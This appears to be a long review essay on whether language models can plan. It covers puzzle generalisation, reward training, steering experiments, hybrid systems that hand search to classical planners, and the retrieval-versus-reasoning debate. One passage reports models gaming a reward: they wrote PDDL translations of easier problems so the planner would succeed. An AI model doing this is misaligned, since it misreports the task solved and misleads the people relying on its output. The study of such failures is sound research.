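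Much smaller models can sometimes solve puzzles larger than those they were trained on. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained two old designs, T5 and GPT-2, on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 and tested them on sizes 8 to 10. Each model was given the current arrangement and the goal, predicted the next arrangement, and then continued from its own prediction. The best T5 model solved 97.3% of Blocksworld problems at the training sizes and 81.0% at the larger ones. GPT-2 solved at most about a quarter at the training sizes and none at the larger ones.

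T5 reads the arrangement and the goal together, while GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it reads the arrangement before it reaches the goal. Mannem and colleagues attribute GPT-2's failure to this difference. They may be right about models this small, but reading from left to right can't be a general barrier, because Qwen2-7B does it too and still solved a third of its longer problems. T5's success also depended on its earlier training on ordinary text, and the researchers attribute its entire Blocksworld score to that training. So training on general text can help a model learn to plan, even when the puzzles look nothing like that text.

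Both models failed almost completely on the Tower of Hanoi, a river crossing and a checker-jumping puzzle, even at the sizes they had trained on. The researchers point out that a solver can check a Blocksworld move by looking at the top of a stack, whereas a river crossing requires checking everyone on both banks. They also blame long solutions, in which small errors build up. But length can't explain the failure on the river crossing, because its solutions averaged under four moves at the training sizes, compared with about six for Blocksworld. For the Tower of Hanoi, a simpler explanation is that there were only 42 puzzles at those sizes, and some of them had to be held back for testing.

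A model trained only on correct plans also learns nothing about recovering from a mistake. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) had models explore while a validator marked their failed attempts. They then trained the models on those failures too, with an explicit action for going back to an earlier step. The clearest test used a maze-like network where the model could see only the next available moves. A tiny Qwen model trained only on correct paths found the way out in 3.8% of cases, while one also trained on failures found it in 76.5%.

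In Blocksworld, the same method raised a larger Qwen model's score from 29.4% to 50.4%, according to the detailed results (the paper's summary gives a gain of 13 points). The model was trained on plans of up to 16 actions and tested on plans of up to 42. Going back seems to have contributed little, since it helped on only about 11% of the nearly 700 problems that this version alone solved. Most of the gain probably came from the extra training examples.

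### New rules and new names

Training carried over much less well to new rules. Huang and colleagues' model found no valid plans for the Tower of Hanoi or for Storage, the two puzzles it hadn't trained on. With renamed versions of Blocksworld and logistics, it often repeated actions from its training puzzles regardless of the problem, even though the logic was the same.

Some changes to the training helped the model obey new rules without helping it reach the goal. On the two new puzzles, shuffling the sentences in the training problems raised the share of plans with no impossible actions from 20.1% to 75.5%. When the model also had to write out each action's conditions and effects, the share reached 100%, but the model still produced no valid plans. It could move disks legally without getting them to the right peg. Following rules and choosing actions that lead to the goal are evidently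 separate skills, at least for a model of this size.

The researchers trained some versions of the model on plans containing deliberate errors, each followed by a marker meaning that the step should be discarded. These versions learned to flag nearly all wrong steps, with few false alarms, but they produced no more valid plans than before.

*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) reports the same sharp limit in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 40,000 examples from ten puzzles in the 2023 planning competition. The model found valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from those puzzles but for none of the problems from two other puzzles.

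These failures are much worse than those of the best commercial models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only about 6% fewer puzzles when Corrêa and colleagues disguised them with new names, and the disguised puzzles included some whose original it never identified. The fine-tuned models were far smaller, and most had to write the plan with little or no written reasoning first. Their results show that training a model to imitate correct plans can produce near-perfect scores without a general ability to plan, but other kinds of training may not have this limit.

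### Rewards for plans that work

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers train reasoning models in much this way, so it matters whether it carries over to unfamiliar problems better than training by imitation does.

Huang and colleagues tried it on their fine-tuned Qwen2-7B. A valid plan earned a reward of 1. An invalid one earned

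reward = length of the longest unbroken run of actions shared with a correct plan / length of the correct plan

so that a plan with 12 of 20 actions right in a row earned 0.6. This raised the score on longer problems from 34.8% to 41.5%, and on the two new puzzles from zero to 12.5%. Renamed puzzles stayed at zero. The first gain isn't a pure test of novelty, because the model practised on a tenth of the longer problems, though ordinary fine-tuning on the same tenth helped less. The second is more interesting but fragile. When the researchers gave the same reward to a version trained to mark its mistakes, it again solved none of the new puzzles.

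With rewards based on a validator's output, the 1.7-billion-parameter model did no better on unseen puzzles, but it reached its best score on familiar ones in half as many passes through the training data.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to translate problems from words into PDDL and left the search to a classical planner. The model received a reward when the planner found a plan. It also learned to judge its own translations and to repair them using the planner's error messages. The trained system solved an average of 70.8% of problems across four *PlanBench* puzzles, including 71% on Mystery Blocksworld. The Mystery Blocksworld score doesn't show that the model can handle new names, because training included that puzzle.

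A model can also earn this kind of reward by describing an easier problem. If the task is to build a tower of three blocks and the translation leaves out the third, the planner will find a plan for two. When the reward depended only on whether the planner found a plan, 35.7% of the translations that led to a plan had changed the task, compared with 6.4% under the full method. Zhang and colleagues credit much of this improvement to the model's learned judgment of its own work. That explanation is puzzling, because the judgment was trained only to predict whether the planner would succeed, and a perfect predictor would give an easy but wrong translation a high score. Their results without the learned judgment also seem inconsistent. On Mystery Blocksworld, the system solves no problems in one comparison and solves 13% faithfully in another.

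The trained system was then given three tests it hadn't been trained on. It scored 90% on logical deduction, 48% on planning trips and 40% on scheduling meetings. GPT-4o's best scores with the methods tested were 66%, 16% and 34%. The first two leads are large, but the six-point lead on meetings is within the margin of error. It is also hard to say how much the training contributed, because the comparison is with GPT-4o instead of the same Qwen model before training.

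Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PlanningBench*, did make that comparison. They generated planning problems in ordinary words, such as drawing up staff rotas or sharing out scarce supplies, each with a checklist of requirements. Even a strong model, GPT-5.4, met every requirement on only 63.2% of the problems. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 300 of the problems, rewarding answers that passed the checks, and then gave it other tests. For the two travel tests, the table shows how often a plan met every requirement.

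| Test | Before training | Trained on 300 problems written by people | Trained on 300 generated problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 28.9% | 33.9% | 46.9% |
| ChinaTravel | 50.9% | 52.4% | 58.4% |
| Average of three tests of following instructions | 38.7% | 41.8% | 45.8% |

This is the best evidence here that practice on some planning problems helps with others. The gains also extended to tests that require keeping track of many instructions but involve no planning in the usual sense.

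The novelty was fairly mild, though. Travel is one of the six families of problems in *PlanningBench*, so the two travel tests contained new problems but not a new kind of task. The model could also do a good part of each test before training. Training with rewards may have taught it to use existing skills more reliably, for example by checking every requirement before answering. A model that solves none of the problems in a new puzzle has no such skills to build on, which may be why rewards did so little for the smaller models.

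The choice of problems mattered more than their number. An earlier batch of about 1,000 generated problems brought no clear benefit. A set in which many answers were acceptable didn't clearly help either, raising the average on the three instruction-following tests by less than a point. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a model can collect partial rewards on such problems without making the whole plan fit together, which it can't do when one answer is clearly best.

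### How a model's representation of a renamed action changes

The training experiments show what a model can do after training, but not how it solves an unfamiliar problem. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* looks inside QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, as it works on renamed Blocksworld problems. The study uses 300 four-block problems, each written with 15 different sets of replacement names. QwQ-32B solved 96% of the ordinary versions and about a third of those with the usual Mystery names.

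The model's score depended heavily on the names it was given. It solved 5% of the problems with gardening words, such as "plant" for picking up a block and "harvest" for putting one down, and 47% with vaguely mystical words such as "illuminate" and "distill". The researchers think names are harder to ignore when they fit together into another familiar activity. Most of the results fit this explanation, but the model solved 27% with cooking words, more than with several sets that had no common theme. Some of the failures may also have come from running out of tokens, since the limit of about 24,600 was little more than a successful solution usually used.

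The model scored 65% on one set of random strings because it recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld, translated it and solved it in about 2,000 tokens. The researchers suspect that this version was in the model's training data and left it out of the analysis that follows.

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a vector, a long list of numbers that changes with the surrounding text. The vector for "attack" in a war story therefore differs from the one for "attack" in a puzzle where it means picking up a block. The researchers tracked this change in three steps.

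1. At a given point in the model's working, they found recent mentions of an action across a batch of solutions and averaged the vectors at one layer.
2. They subtracted the average for all four actions, which removes what the actions have in common and leaves what distinguishes one from another.
3. They averaged the result over all the sets of names. The meanings of "attack", "illuminate" and "plant" should then largely cancel out and leave whatever the model represents about picking up a block.

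The model's vectors for "attack" and "illuminate" grew more alike until about 7,000 tokens, as they should if the model works out what an action does. Their similarity then levelled off, at roughly the point where the model usually stopped examining single actions and began putting them in order. The vectors also grew more like those from ordinary Blocksworld, so the model seems to form a similar representation of the action whatever its name.

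The researchers also report that vectors for different actions moved further apart. This is much weaker evidence, because the subtraction in step 2 makes the four vectors add up to zero. So as one lines up more closely with an average, the others must on the whole point away from that average.

### What the base model shares

This ability to give a word a new meaning from its context seems to come from ordinary training on text rather than from QwQ-32B's training for reasoning. When the researchers fed QwQ-32B's written reasoning to the base model it was built from, the base model's vectors changed in much the same way, only slightly more slowly. Training for reasoning adds the habit of writing thousands of tokens about the problem, which provide the context for the new meanings.

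This fits the earlier finding that Qwen3.5-27B planned far better when it could write out its working. It also suggests that the early language models had part of what they needed to solve renamed puzzles but never produced the text that would have let them use it.

However, adaptation is not enough to solve the problems. A version of Qwen-32B trained on DeepSeek's reasoning showed the same convergence but solved only 8% of the Mystery problems. A vector can come to represent the meaning that the surrounding text gives "attack" even if the model then uses that information poorly.

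### What steering proves

To find out whether the refined vectors help to solve problems, the researchers inserted them early. They collected vectors from about 7,000 tokens into successful solutions. Then, on 100 other problems, they changed the model's own vectors wherever it mentioned an action or relation between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. The new vector was

h′ = ⅔h + ⅓v

where h is the model's own vector and v the refined one, with h′ then rescaled to the length of h. The model continued from there as usual. Researchers call this kind of intervention steering. It can show that a representation affects an answer, whereas the similarity measurements show only that the representation changes while the model works.

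With the usual Mystery names, steering raised the score from 33% to about 43%. The paper highlights this result, but it is close to the best case. It comes from the best of four layers for one set of names, tested on only 100 problems. Averaged over 14 sets of names, the statistically significant gains were between 1.4 and 1.8 percentage points. The researchers ran eight such tests, and none of the results would remain significant after a standard correction for that number.

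The controls complicate this result. In the early layers, random noise also improved the score, perhaps because it disrupted the misleading everyday meanings of the words. In the later layers, vectors assigned to the wrong actions helped about as much as correctly assigned ones. The wrong vectors did harm only in the middle layers, as expected if the model relies on the difference between actions.

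Two further tests give somewhat better support. When the researchers subtracted the refined vectors from the model's own, the model's score fell by 2.3 to 2.9 points more than when they subtracted mismatched ones. They also replaced the vectors for each action with the average over all sets of names, and the model did better with the correct averages than with shuffled ones. But it kept a reasonable score even when they used the same vector for every action, so it must have recovered much of the missing information from elsewhere.

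Together, the interventions make it likely that the refined vectors carry some information that the model uses. But the effects are small, which suggests that other things matter more to its success, such as keeping track of the blocks and checking the plan. The interventions also cover only one model and one puzzle. Running the same tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which does almost as well with new names, would be more informative, but outsiders can't inspect its vectors.

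### False first steps

The adaptation takes thousands of tokens, so a model may be least reliable when it starts to write. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) propose another reason to expect this in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*. They argue that because the text a model produces differs slightly from the human text it learned from, a prompt written by a person is slightly out of distribution for the model, however ordinary it looks.

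They express the idea with Bayes' rule. If I is the prompt and s is a possible response, then

P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) × P(s)

where P(s) is how likely the response is in general and P(I | s) is how well it fits the prompt. When the prompt is a little strange, many responses seem to fit it about equally well, so the model leans on its general habits. As it writes, its own text makes up more of what it is reading. The fit becomes clearer, and the response moves towards what the prompt asked for.

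In the first of two experiments, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B each wrote lists of 60 random guesses at people's heights. Yan and colleagues tried to predict a number in the list from the model's internal vectors eight tokens earlier. Their predictions were much better late in the list, where the vectors accounted for nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. They take this as a sign that the models' plans had settled. But the models always chose the most likely next token, so the lists may have become repetitive, and a repeating list is easy to predict even if the model has no plan.

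The task in the second experiment has right answers. The models saw 64 numbers drawn at random around a mean and had to continue the series. Their first numbers tended to be too low, and later ones came closer to the mean. The researchers then showed each model only the 64 numbers it had written and asked it to continue them. With a true mean of 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the original series and 9.4 after its own.

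When the true mean was 0 or 50, Llama's first number was also clearly closer to it after the model's own series than after the original one, but at 30 and −30 it was further away. For Qwen, none of the seven differences was statistically significant. The experiment doesn't compare human writing with a model's, because a computer drew the original numbers and a person wrote the instructions in both conditions.

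Neither task is a planning problem in the sense used here, because neither has a goal to reach or actions with conditions. Yan and colleagues say that the pattern may not hold for ordinary text. If it did hold for planning problems, a model should do better after restating the problem in its own words, even when the original wording is clear. Obadinma and Zhu found gains when models replaced strange names with sensible ones, but that doesn't test this prediction, because the new names also restored the meaning. A simple test would be to have models paraphrase ordinary Blocksworld problems before solving them.

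## Systems that hand the search to a planner

Researchers can also find out where a language model goes wrong by taking part of the job away from it. In a hybrid system, the model only translates the problem from words into PDDL, and a classical planner does the search. Suppose the planner solves every problem that the model translates correctly, which is a share t of the total, and the model solves a share d when it plans alone. The model's failures then divide into

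1 − d = (1 − t) + (t − d)

where 1 − t is the share lost to misunderstanding the problem and t − d is the share lost to search. A model that solves 30% of problems alone and 90% with a planner would owe 10 points of its 70-point shortfall to misunderstanding and 60 to search. The split is rough. A model can understand a problem and still make a mistake in PDDL, so 1 − t probably overstates the misunderstanding.

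### Stacking meteorites in 2022

Collins and colleagues built a hybrid in the second part of their 2022 study. They generated 100 problems about stacking household objects on a table, so that a program could check the plans. Each problem had three versions: a simple goal, the same goal with one extra requirement, and the same goal with several. The extra requirements involved things seldom found on a table, such as a meteorite or corduroy pants. These requirements gave the solver more to achieve, whereas the bans in the first part of the study removed tools.

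GPT-Neo, an open language model, read three solved examples and wrote its plans in English. A program then converted the plans into actions and simulated them. In the hybrid system, Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on computer code, read three example translations and wrote the PDDL for a planner.

In one problem, a notebook lies on a writing pad with a tissue box on top of it, and a tablet lies beside them on the table. The goal is to have nothing on the notebook. GPT-Neo proposed moving the tablet onto the notebook, which would cover it even if the tissue box weren't already there. A hybrid would handle the same problem in three stages:

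1. **Translation.** The model writes the starting facts: on(tissue box, notebook), on(notebook, writing pad), on-table(writing pad), on-table(tablet), clear(tissue box) and clear(tablet). The goal is clear(notebook).
2. **Search.** Only an object with nothing on it can move. The planner therefore has three moves to try: the tissue box to the table, the tissue box onto the tablet, or the tablet onto the tissue box.
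3. **Plan.** Moving the tissue box to the table makes clear(notebook) true, so the planner can stop there and return that single move.

The hybrid did much better overall (p < 0.001), and GPT-Neo solved none of the problems with several extra requirements. But both systems got worse as requirements were added, and the interaction between system and condition was not significant. The study therefore didn't show statistically that the hybrid was more robust, although the paper's summary describes it that way. A floor effect may have hidden a difference, but Collins and colleagues also suggest that Codex may have had trouble translating the unusual goals.

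A bigger weakness is that the two systems used different language models. Some of the hybrid's lead may have come from Codex being better than GPT-Neo, so we can't tell from the gap how much of the failure lay in search. Having Codex plan directly as well would have fixed this.

### The same model with and without a planner

La Malfa and colleagues did make that comparison with much newer models. Their system has a model write the PDDL and then revise it up to four times, using error messages from a validator and a planner. The first four tests below come from *PlanBench* and a set of travel and scheduling problems, and the last uses long Sokoban corridors.

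| Model and test | Alone | With a planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, logistics | 49.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4, Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4, trip planning | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Mystery Blocksworld | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Sokoban | 76% | 68% |

On the first two tests, GPT-5.4 could evidently describe every problem correctly, so nearly all of its failures without the planner came from search. Even the Mystery names didn't stop it from translating the rules. But GPT-5.4 did surprisingly badly without the planner, averaging about 28% on the four *PlanBench* puzzles, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%. GPT-5.4 may have been answering with little or no written working, in which case the planner was making up for reasoning that the model could have done itself.

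The planner barely helped Gemini 3 Flash on *PlanBench* because the model already solved nearly all the problems without it. On Sokoban, Gemini 3 Flash did worse with the planner, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 78% to 20%. A model that can already solve a puzzle may still make mistakes when translating it for the planner.

In trip planning, a language model can misread the problem in a way that the planner cannot correct. The official answers count a day of travel between two cities as a day in both, but La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only in the city of departure. If GPT-5.4 did the same, the planner was solving a different problem from the one in the answer key. Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.4% without a planner, so it presumably read the question as the benchmark's designers intended.

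There is also some evidence that smaller models improve least at the search part of planning. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave open models of up to 27 billion parameters eight kinds of question about planning problems. Larger models with more written working got better at judging whether an action was possible and what it would change, but hardly improved at judging which situations could ever be reached, which a planner works out by searching.

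### Rules and goals that are hard to translate

Translation is easiest when each sentence of the problem corresponds to one line of PDDL. The one-sentence additions to Blocksworld, which often halved models' success, don't translate this way. For example, one rule says that the yellow block must move immediately after the red one. A model that plans directly only has to insert two actions, but a translator using basic PDDL has to invent a new fact, such as "yellow is due", which becomes true whenever the hand releases the red block. While that fact is true, the hand must not take any other block. The rule therefore changes the conditions or effects of all four actions.

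In Huang and colleagues' tests of these additions, translation still worked well when the problems used new names, though the new names badly hurt direct planning. But when the researchers also added a sentence to the renamed problems, translation's success rate fell by at least two-thirds for all four models tested. On the standard problems, direct planning did better overall, with or without the additions. After the models had used error messages to repair their PDDL, most of the remaining mistakes were in meaning, such as leaving out a fact needed to express the rule. The researchers also tried PDDL3, an extension of the language with its own notation for such rules. It gave worse results, probably because the models had seen too little of it in training, which suggests that an unfamiliar formal language can make a hybrid fail even when the English is familiar.

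Ordinary people's goals also may not fit the formal rules. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 goals, mostly for testing video games, from employees of their company, Filuta AI. More than half came from people who had never used PDDL and hadn't seen the formal rules. Half the goals could be expressed under those rules, and the correct response to the other half was to say that they couldn't be. Six models from 2025 got between 92% and 96% right.

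That is a good result for informal language, though some goals were almost formal already, such as parking car_00 at curb_0 with car_07 directly behind it. The more worrying errors came on goals with no correct translation, such as hiding under a staircase or building "an army of 5 tanks" in a game with several kinds of tank. Each model translated two to four of these 45 goals anyway. An earlier prompt led to many more of these errors, and Balyo and colleagues reduced them by adding examples of why a goal might be impossible to express. A planner can't catch this kind of error because it doesn't receive the original request.

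A classical planner can fail because of a small difference in vocabulary. In some of the household tasks in *EvoPlan*, the goal uses "hot" where the formal rules use "heated", or the reverse. The planner Fast Downward solved all 59 tasks whose goal words appeared in the rules and none of the other 75. EvoPlan has a language model match the words once, then write plans and repair them with a validator's help. It solved at least 97% of the same tasks with each of three open models. The comparison overstates how well the language model plans, because Fast Downward was given the mismatched words. It would probably have solved the other 75 tasks if the words had been matched, since it solved every fully described household task where the vocabularies agreed.

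### Large problems and short descriptions

Handing over the search should help most on large problems, where a plan may run to hundreds of steps. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, tested this on Blocksworld problems with 5 to 100 blocks. By 30 blocks, each of the three models solved at most 20% of the problems when planning directly. When translating the problems for a planner instead, Gemini 3 Flash got every one right even at 100 blocks. Qwen2.5-Coder, an older open model, translated 30% correctly at that size but 100% when it worked one sentence at a time, so its main difficulty was apparently keeping track of a long text.

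These problems list every block, so the description grows with the problem. People usually describe large problems more briefly. A sentence saying that there are 10,000 blocks, with all the even-numbered ones in one stack, takes a few seconds to read but needs tens of thousands of lines of PDDL. Jiang and colleagues wrote compact descriptions for four puzzles. Direct planning almost always failed, and plain translation often got much worse as the puzzles grew. They then had the models write a short Python program to produce the PDDL. The best models got every problem right this way, and their reasoning stayed about the same length as the problems grew.

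Writing a program still requires reading the description carefully. In one version of Childsnack, the children wait at three tables, and the first child sits with the last group instead of with the second child. Qwen's program divided the children into consecutive groups. This mistake resembles the errors on altered riddles.

The comparison between translation and direct planning is not entirely fair, because the two were scored differently. The classical planner often ran out of time on the large problems, so Jiang and colleagues counted a translation as a success if it matched the official PDDL file, even if no planner had found a plan. The models that planned directly had to produce the whole plan. Their poor scores also seem to conflict with the tests with one-sentence additions, where Gemini 3 Flash still performed well at 50 blocks. Different prompts or limits on reasoning may explain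 the conflict, but the apparent collapse at 30 blocks is still weak evidence about what the model can do.

Planners can also help models correct their translations. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, tested this on problems with 10 to 40 objects. With an untrained model, the planner's success rate fell from about 13% at 10 objects to 9% at 40. With a model trained on correct translations and allowed up to five rounds of repairs, the planner's success rate was still about 42% at 40 objects.

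Most of that gain seems to have come from the training. Across all sizes, training raised the planner's success rate with Llama 3.1 8B from 9.7% to 80.1%, and feedback then raised it only to 80.7%. Feedback helped some other models more, but never by more than about eight points. Feedback is useful when, for example, the model leaves out a road and no truck can reach its destination. But a model could also get a plan by adding a road that the text never mentioned.

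### Guarantees, cost and shortest plans

It was easier to argue for handing the search to a planner when GPT-4 solved about a third of small Blocksworld problems than it is now that Gemini 3.1 Pro can match a leading planner on its own. A planner's guarantee that its plans are correct, the usual argument for using one, covers only the PDDL it receives. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, accepted a translation only if a planner solved it, a validator approved the plan, and a language model judged it faithful to the original text. Many accepted translations still didn't match the official version, including some by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Some mismatches may be harmless differences in how the problem was written, but other translations had the wrong starting situation or goal.

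If someone has written correct formal rules, a validator can check a reasoning model's plan as strictly as a planner's. But a planner can also prove that no plan exists, or that no shorter one does, if it uses a suitable search method and has enough time.

Hybrids also need a source for their formal rules. *TESS* (2026), a system for planning robots' actions, criticizes classical planners for depending on experts to write these rules, and most hybrids for struggling when there are many objects. Game testing offers the strongest practical case for a hybrid because it avoids much of this difficulty. An expert writes the rules once, hundreds of tests can use them, and the starting situation comes directly from the game. The language model only has to translate the goal, and a person can check that translation because the task is small.

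Planners also save tokens once the formal problem exists. With Qwen3-32B writing and repairing the plans, *EvoPlan* used about 273,000 tokens on 100 ordinary Blocksworld problems and 1.69 million on 100 with Mystery names. Fast Downward solved every problem in both sets without using any tokens. A hybrid still needs tokens to translate the problem, but may use far fewer than a model that works through the whole search in words.

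The advantage of using a planner is clearest when the task requires the shortest plan, because easy methods that waste moves are then ruled out. When La Malfa and colleagues required the shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi, a planner raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 73% to 91%. In Blocksworld, the planner made no difference on problems needing up to 8 actions but added 7 percentage points on those needing 10 to 12. The strongest models of late 2026 may need less help, but nobody seems to have published a similar test of them.

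A validator doesn't help here, because it also accepts plans with unnecessary actions. In an example from *EvoPlan*, the model needed four attempts to stack a yellow block on a pink one and the pink one on an orange one. Its final plan has eight actions, but six would have been enough, because the model puts the yellow block down and immediately picks it up again. The paper still describes the plan as the shortest possible.

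## What the gaps imply about learned reasoning

A classical planner does equally well whatever names a puzzle uses, but language models usually do worse when the names change, and some early ones failed completely. It is tempting to conclude that language models don't reason. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. A solver that reasons from a problem's rules does just as well after a change that leaves those rules the same.
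2. Language models do worse after such changes.
3. Language models therefore don't reason from the rules.
4. A solver that doesn't reason from the rules must be retrieving answers, or pieces of answers, from what it has learned.
5. Language models therefore retrieve.

### Changes that shouldn't matter

The first step can't be right as it stands, because people reason, yet they can take 16 times as long to solve the same puzzle when its story changes.

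A weaker version is more plausible. A solver that reasons might slow down or make more mistakes after a change of names, but its success rate shouldn't collapse. The argument then deals in probabilities, and Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should count:

odds of retrieval afterwards = odds of retrieval beforehand × P(result | retrieval) / P(result | reasoning)

Suppose 90% of solvers that retrieve and 10% of solvers that reason would collapse after renaming. A collapse like GPT-4's would then multiply by nine the odds that a solver retrieves rather than reasons. If 5% of solvers that retrieve and 50% of solvers that reason would lose only a little, a small loss like Gemini 3.1 Pro's would divide those odds by ten. These percentages are invented, and the real ones depend partly on how often people collapse on a renamed planning puzzle, which nobody seems to have measured.

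The altered riddles and the car wash question give better evidence of retrieval. The change does matter in these problems, and models often give the answer that suits the familiar version. A merely confused solver would make varied mistakes, so this particular one is hard to explain without memory. But a model that has memorised an answer doesn't always repeat it, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on the altered riddles showed.

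How much worse models do after irrelevant changes now depends on the model. GPT-4 lost nearly all of its score when the names changed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 6%. Corrêa and colleagues think the question of whether language models can plan is becoming settled, and that it is now more productive to ask what to build with them. They take the losses after renaming as a sign that models still use the meanings of words, and Gemini's small loss as a sign that it can also plan without them. Their conclusion covers only problems with fully stated rules where any valid plan will do. They say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest.

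GPT-5 produced the longest plan in the tests, which took 1,729 steps to move passengers up and down in a lift. The problem was new, so GPT-5 can't have memorised the plan, but it could have learned a general procedure for lifts and applied it hundreds of times. The two sides disagree mainly about whether to call that retrieval or reasoning.

### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University who helped to create *PlanBench*, is the best-known defender of the retrieval view, but his position has shifted. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues, including Kambhampati, called earlier language models approximate retrievers but wrote that o1 seemed to have been trained as an "approximate reasoner", though they didn't think it was a very good one. On 110 Blocksworld problems that needed 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview solved only 23.6%, and it recognised 27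 of 100 impossible problems as impossible.

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) give reasoning a smaller role in explaining reasoning models than they had the year before. They describe training on checked answers as compiling a checker's verdicts into the model. A model that once needed an outside checker to pick out its good guesses then produces good guesses more often. On this account, it has absorbed the results of checking without necessarily learning to check.

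More recently, in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati offered the working hypothesis that reasoning models still perform approximate retrieval. He places this between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He compares the models' written working to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the words hardly matter as long as they bring back something useful.

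Some of Kambhampati's evidence comes from models trained on the records of a search program. The program follows exact rules, so he and his colleagues could check whether the models' working followed them too, and much of it didn't. For example, a model might remove an item from a list that didn't contain it and still reach the right answer. The test problems were of the same kind as the training problems, so unfamiliarity can't explain these errors. Kambhampati's laboratory also found that replacing correct working with incorrect or irrelevant working didn't lower a model's score on a formal task.

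Quanta Magazine describes similar results from other groups. In one study, models could use rows of dots in place of written reasoning steps. In another, 30 to 60% of the steps that open models wrote had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

These results are good evidence that the steps a model writes out don't reliably show how it reached its answer, but much weaker evidence that it retrieved the answer. A step can help produce an answer without meaning what it seems to mean, and if up to 60% of the steps barely mattered, at least 40% did matter. Most of the experiments used small or open models, and the researchers Quanta interviewed accepted that the findings might not hold for the newest commercial ones.

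### Two jobs for written working

Writing out its reasoning can help a model remember facts. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts they can't directly recall* (Dickson, 2026) reports a study by Google Research and the Technion in which GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts tested, but couldn't recall about a third without extra reasoning. Longer reasoning recovered up to 65% of the facts that the models couldn't recall directly. Kambhampati's comparison with mumbling would lead us to expect this.

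But some problems have no stored answer to recall. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on three kinds of generated yes-or-no problem, with 500 problems of each size. One kind asks whether a network contains a path between two points, which is a simple form of planning because it asks only whether any series of moves reaches the goal. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2's accuracy quickly fell to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning on, even at the lowest setting, it was nearly always right, and the number of tokens it used grew roughly in proportion to problem size.

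Working through a network piece by piece would take twice as long if the network were twice the size, whereas recalling something from memory wouldn't obviously do so. GPT-5.2 may well have learned the method from text, but it still had to apply that method to a network it had never seen, which is reasoning from the rules in any sense that matters for planning.

*State over Tokens* (2025) offers a way to reconcile this with Kambhampati's evidence. A language model computes each new token in a separate pass, and the text so far carries the process from one pass to the next. The working therefore stores intermediate results, like the digits someone carries while adding up a column of figures. The words can store these results even if their English meaning is a poor guide to what they store, so the working can be essential to the computation without explaining it.

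Training can also move a task from reasoning towards something more like retrieval. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025), models' written reasoning grew longer as they began to learn a task, then shorter as they mastered it. By the end, they could do the task even when the researchers removed the written reasoning. People also can learn a puzzle's rules so well that they no longer have to think about them, and we wouldn't usually say they had stopped understanding the puzzle.

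The fourth step of the argument therefore fails too, because a solver can retrieve and reason at once. If "approximate retrieval" includes recalling a method, adapting it and combining it with others to make a correct new plan, then it covers a great deal of human reasoning, and the claim that models retrieve becomes much weaker. A narrower version, which is easier to test, predicts that among equally hard problems, a model will do worse on those less like its training examples. The fine-tuned models that solved none of the problems in new puzzles fit that prediction very well. Gemini 3.1 Pro fits it much less well, since its performance fell no more on the renamed puzzles it failed to recognise than on those it recognised.

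Kambhampati also says that reasoning models have an "inference horizon", a limit on how many steps their training lets them follow, and that Apple's 2025 puzzles exposed it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that Apple's results came from a quirk of training that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that answer, but the much longer plans of newer models show that the limit has increased. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that we want a system that applies a procedure reliably, whether or not we call it reasoning. Reliability is a better standard for planning than whether a model reasons, because researchers can measure it.

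### Learning to plan from text alone

People on both sides of the debate often conflate three claims: that predicting text is enough to produce robust planning, that training on checkable answers is enough, and that a model that plans well works the way people do. Evidence for one may well have no bearing on the others.

Collins and colleagues concluded that modelling the distribution of language alone, as text prediction does, "may not be sufficient" to capture the computations behind planning and explanation.

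In principle, predicting text could require any amount of planning. If a text gives a new Blocksworld problem and then the shortest plan, a program that always predicted the next word correctly would have to solve the problem. The dispute is therefore about what training on real text produces in practice, and the early results support Collins and colleagues. GPT-3 was very bad at both everyday plans and block puzzles. GPT-4, which had more training of other kinds, still depended heavily on familiar words.

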